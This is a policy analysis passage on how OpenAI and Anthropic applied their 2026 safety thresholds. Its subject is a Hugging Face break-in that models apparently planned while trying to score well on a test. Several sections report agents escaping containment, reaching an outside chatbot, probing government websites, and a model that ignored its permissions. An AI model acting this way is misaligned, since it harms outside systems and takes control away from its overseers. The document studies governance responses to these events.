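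Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the level above High is Critical. As Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) explains, a model reaches it by fitting either of two descriptions:

- With tools and no human involvement, it can find unknown software flaws of all severity levels and build working exploits for them in many hardened, real-world critical systems.
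- Given only a high-level goal, it can plan and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish.

In either case OpenAI promised to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security standards fit for a Critical model.

*AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...* (Nolan, 2026) quotes several people who thought the models had reached the Critical level. Nathan Calvin of Encode said the unreleased model looked "awfully like" it met the criteria, and asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Tyler Johnson, founder of the Midas Project, pointed out that the model had worked independently over a weekend and combined several unknown flaws. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

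Johnson also gave the best counterargument, that the models may not have found flaws "of all severity levels" and OpenAI might want to see a more serious kind, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of a computer's operating system. But this doubt affects only the first description. The attack is closer to the second, because the models planned it themselves while trying to do well on a test. OpenAI could still have replied that Hugging Face was not a hardened target, or that the attack was not new enough.

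The company made neither argument. Its spokesperson did not respond to Nolan's questions about the threshold, but said the company was conducting a review and would publish a technical report.

The break-in also undermined OpenAI's defence in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. In February, OpenAI had said that a High model needed protection against misaligned behaviour only if it could also work alone for long periods. The models involved in July reportedly worked alone for days. Johnson asked where the safeguards were now.

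### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

Reuters reported that OpenAI said on 7 August it could not rule out that an unreleased model called Astra was Critical. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet tighter controls. On 18 August, OpenAI gave two reasons for concern in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*: the Hugging Face incident and, "separately", the preliminary evidence about Astra.

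Axios reported the same day that OpenAI had paused some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. The two-week pause covered the training that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned run until 28 August.

On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that, based on further evidence and tests, the model met the Critical threshold. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level. The company's summary of the threshold did not mention severity levels, so the designation did not settle the July argument about that phrase. According to the news agency AFP, OpenAI began releasing the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra.

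Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on when Astra became Critical. If that was on 1 September, OpenAI complied fairly easily, because it had strengthened its safeguards by then and the framework requires it only to specify the necessary standards before resuming. If Astra was already Critical on 7 August, OpenAI should have halted until those standards existed, but it paused only partially. If the experts were right about the July models, it should have halted even earlier. Because OpenAI decides when a model has crossed the threshold, it also largely decides when the promise applies.

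In 2025, OpenAI labelled ChatGPT agent High in biology even though it lacked definitive evidence that the model was. In 2026, when it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, it took 25 days to apply the label, and by then it had resumed its largest training run. This is what one would expect if the burden of a designation affects its timing. However, OpenAI had accepted some of that burden before it applied the label. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of computing.

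On 27 October, eight weeks after first classifying a model as Critical, OpenAI released another Critical model, GPT-6.1 Terra, to all ChatGPT Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users and to outside developers. It charged developers half as much as for the previous Terra, and Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's own example of a use was entering invoices into accounting software. OpenAI kept the protections it had built for Astra. If these protections work, the release was reasonable, because the framework allows a company to sell a dangerous model that it has made safe. Still, OpenAI had once associated the Critical level with halting development, and it was now applying that level to a cheap office product.

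### The September pause and the shelved model

OpenAI paused again in September, this time more widely. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run reached an outside chatbot, which it should not have been able to do. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. Neither news agency reported that OpenAI acted because a model had crossed a capability threshold.

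Days later, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, its next flagship, because the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions in internal tests. The Preparedness Framework's capability thresholds concern what a model is able to do, so none of them covered this problem with how the model behaved.

These decisions were expensive. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI says the training pause hurt it competitively, and that it paused without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. But a purely commercial company might have done much the same after the events of that summer. A model that ignores its permissions can damage a customer's systems, and another public break-in could have cost OpenAI more than a late release. OpenAI's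 shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is therefore weaker evidence of sacrifice than Anthropic's delay of Mythos, because the danger from Mythos was mainly to people who were not Anthropic's customers.

The sequence is also evidence against replacing triggers with a developer's judgment. OpenAI built its strictest containment only after its models had escaped. It wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now trains frontier models without live internet access, and that the July incident showed why it should not rely on isolation alone.

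The fixed rule failed in July too. OpenAI had published its definition of Critical more than a year earlier, but this did nothing to prevent the break-in, because OpenAI had not found that any model met the definition. The definition did give outsiders a standard they could quote within days. Calvin could point to a sentence and ask whether OpenAI would follow it, which nobody could have done in the case of Mythos.

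### Anthropic's research threshold and the November delay

Anthropic set its AI research threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress. In its August Risk Report, the company put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to Zinner, METR, which had read the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures. METR called it plausible that the threshold had been crossed by July, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

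When a result is this close to the threshold, the ruling depends on the burden of proof. On 9 November, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Under the old precautionary default, that uncertainty would have counted as a crossing, but under the current policy it did not affect the ruling.

The next day, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold after all, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner found no announcement of this in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. A week earlier, Anthropic had also told investors that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened, although the policy depends on the company noticing such accelerations.

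The determination may have had less effect than it appears to, because Anthropic's delay commitments depend on whether a given model exceeds the threshold, and its newest released model did not. The commitment for when Anthropic is in the lead also covers a model it is about to develop, but it would have applied only if Anthropic had clear evidence that no competitor was close.

Before the share sale, Anthropic showed little sign of slowing down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from its October prospectus that it would accept outside evaluators on its own but would pace its development only if the whole industry did. He also read its core plan as using AI to improve AI, which the company described as necessary to keep up with rivals. In the amended filing of 2 November, Anthropic warned that this could advance its models faster than it could build and test safeguards.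 It was considering another change to its policy to preserve human control, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay its next model by at least six weeks. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company postponed pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to January. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security and was now moving more than 100 others. It had also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that the company may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

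This work resembles what Anthropic's policy calls for at the research threshold, such as ambitious security projects and closer monitoring of its own development, but the policy does not call for a delay at that threshold. The threshold most likely influenced the decision to delay without requiring it. Outside pressure may also have contributed. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement about the risks the company was taking, which more than 1,000 people have signed. AI companies also faced new lawsuits over loss of control. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports both, though the newsletter belongs to the Center for AI Safety, which led the statement. It also reports that the share sale raised more than $81 billion, which made a six-week delay easier to afford.

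| Decision in 2026 | Written threshold | Incident | Outside pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back Mythos, February to June | None | None given as a reason | Unclear |
| OpenAI pauses some training, August | Astra possibly Critical | Hugging Face break-in | Experts had publicly asked about a halt |
| OpenAI pauses more widely, September | None | Agent reached an outside chatbot | Calls for a slower pace |
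| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | None | Followed the earlier incidents | Calls for a slower pace |
| Anthropic delays training, November | Research threshold met, but no delay required | None, according to Amodei | Public statement and lawsuits |

At most one of these five decisions carried out what a written threshold required. That is hard to reconcile with the view that developers dropped fixed rules simply to go faster. But every OpenAI decision in the table followed an incident, and Anthropic's second decision followed a determination it may have made months late.

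### OpenAI's proposal for new limits

OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, but it was still using the April 2025 thresholds when it released GPT-6.1 Terra ten weeks later. In the meantime it had added a different kind of requirement. OpenAI wrote in November that a model must pass a safety review before each move from research to internal use to public release, and that it now uses safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. Reviewers assess whether the protections are sufficient for the model's abilities and access. OpenAI wrote that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these determinations, so it has not promised that the group will review them all.

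Hours after Amodei's essay of 30 November, OpenAI again backed fixed limits, this time for all developers. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared standards under which a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate each time a model was about to pass a set level of ability, InfoCom reports. At the first level, the company would mainly have to show that people could still monitor how the model worked, since OpenAI has found that this becomes harder as models improve. The proposal left open who would enforce the limits.

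OpenAI wants to base the limits mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. The usual formula is

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N)

Each p is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that came next, and N is the number of pieces. Lower perplexity is better. A model that always gave the right piece a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4.

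A developer can calculate perplexity quickly for any model, without recruiting the volunteers or experts that the biology tests require. But it is hard to compare between companies, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges. One reason is that their software divides text differently. Suppose two models give a passage the same overall probability, e⁻²⁰⁰, but one divides it into 100 pieces and the other into 150. The first has a perplexity of e², or about 7.4, and the second of e^1.33, or about 3.8. The second looks nearly twice as good, although both predicted the passage equally well.

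Pachocki also accepts that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore make a model much better at hacking without bringing it any closer to the limit. OpenAI published its perplexity figures to help establish a common measure, but they come from its internal code, and InfoCom notes that nobody outside the company can verify them.
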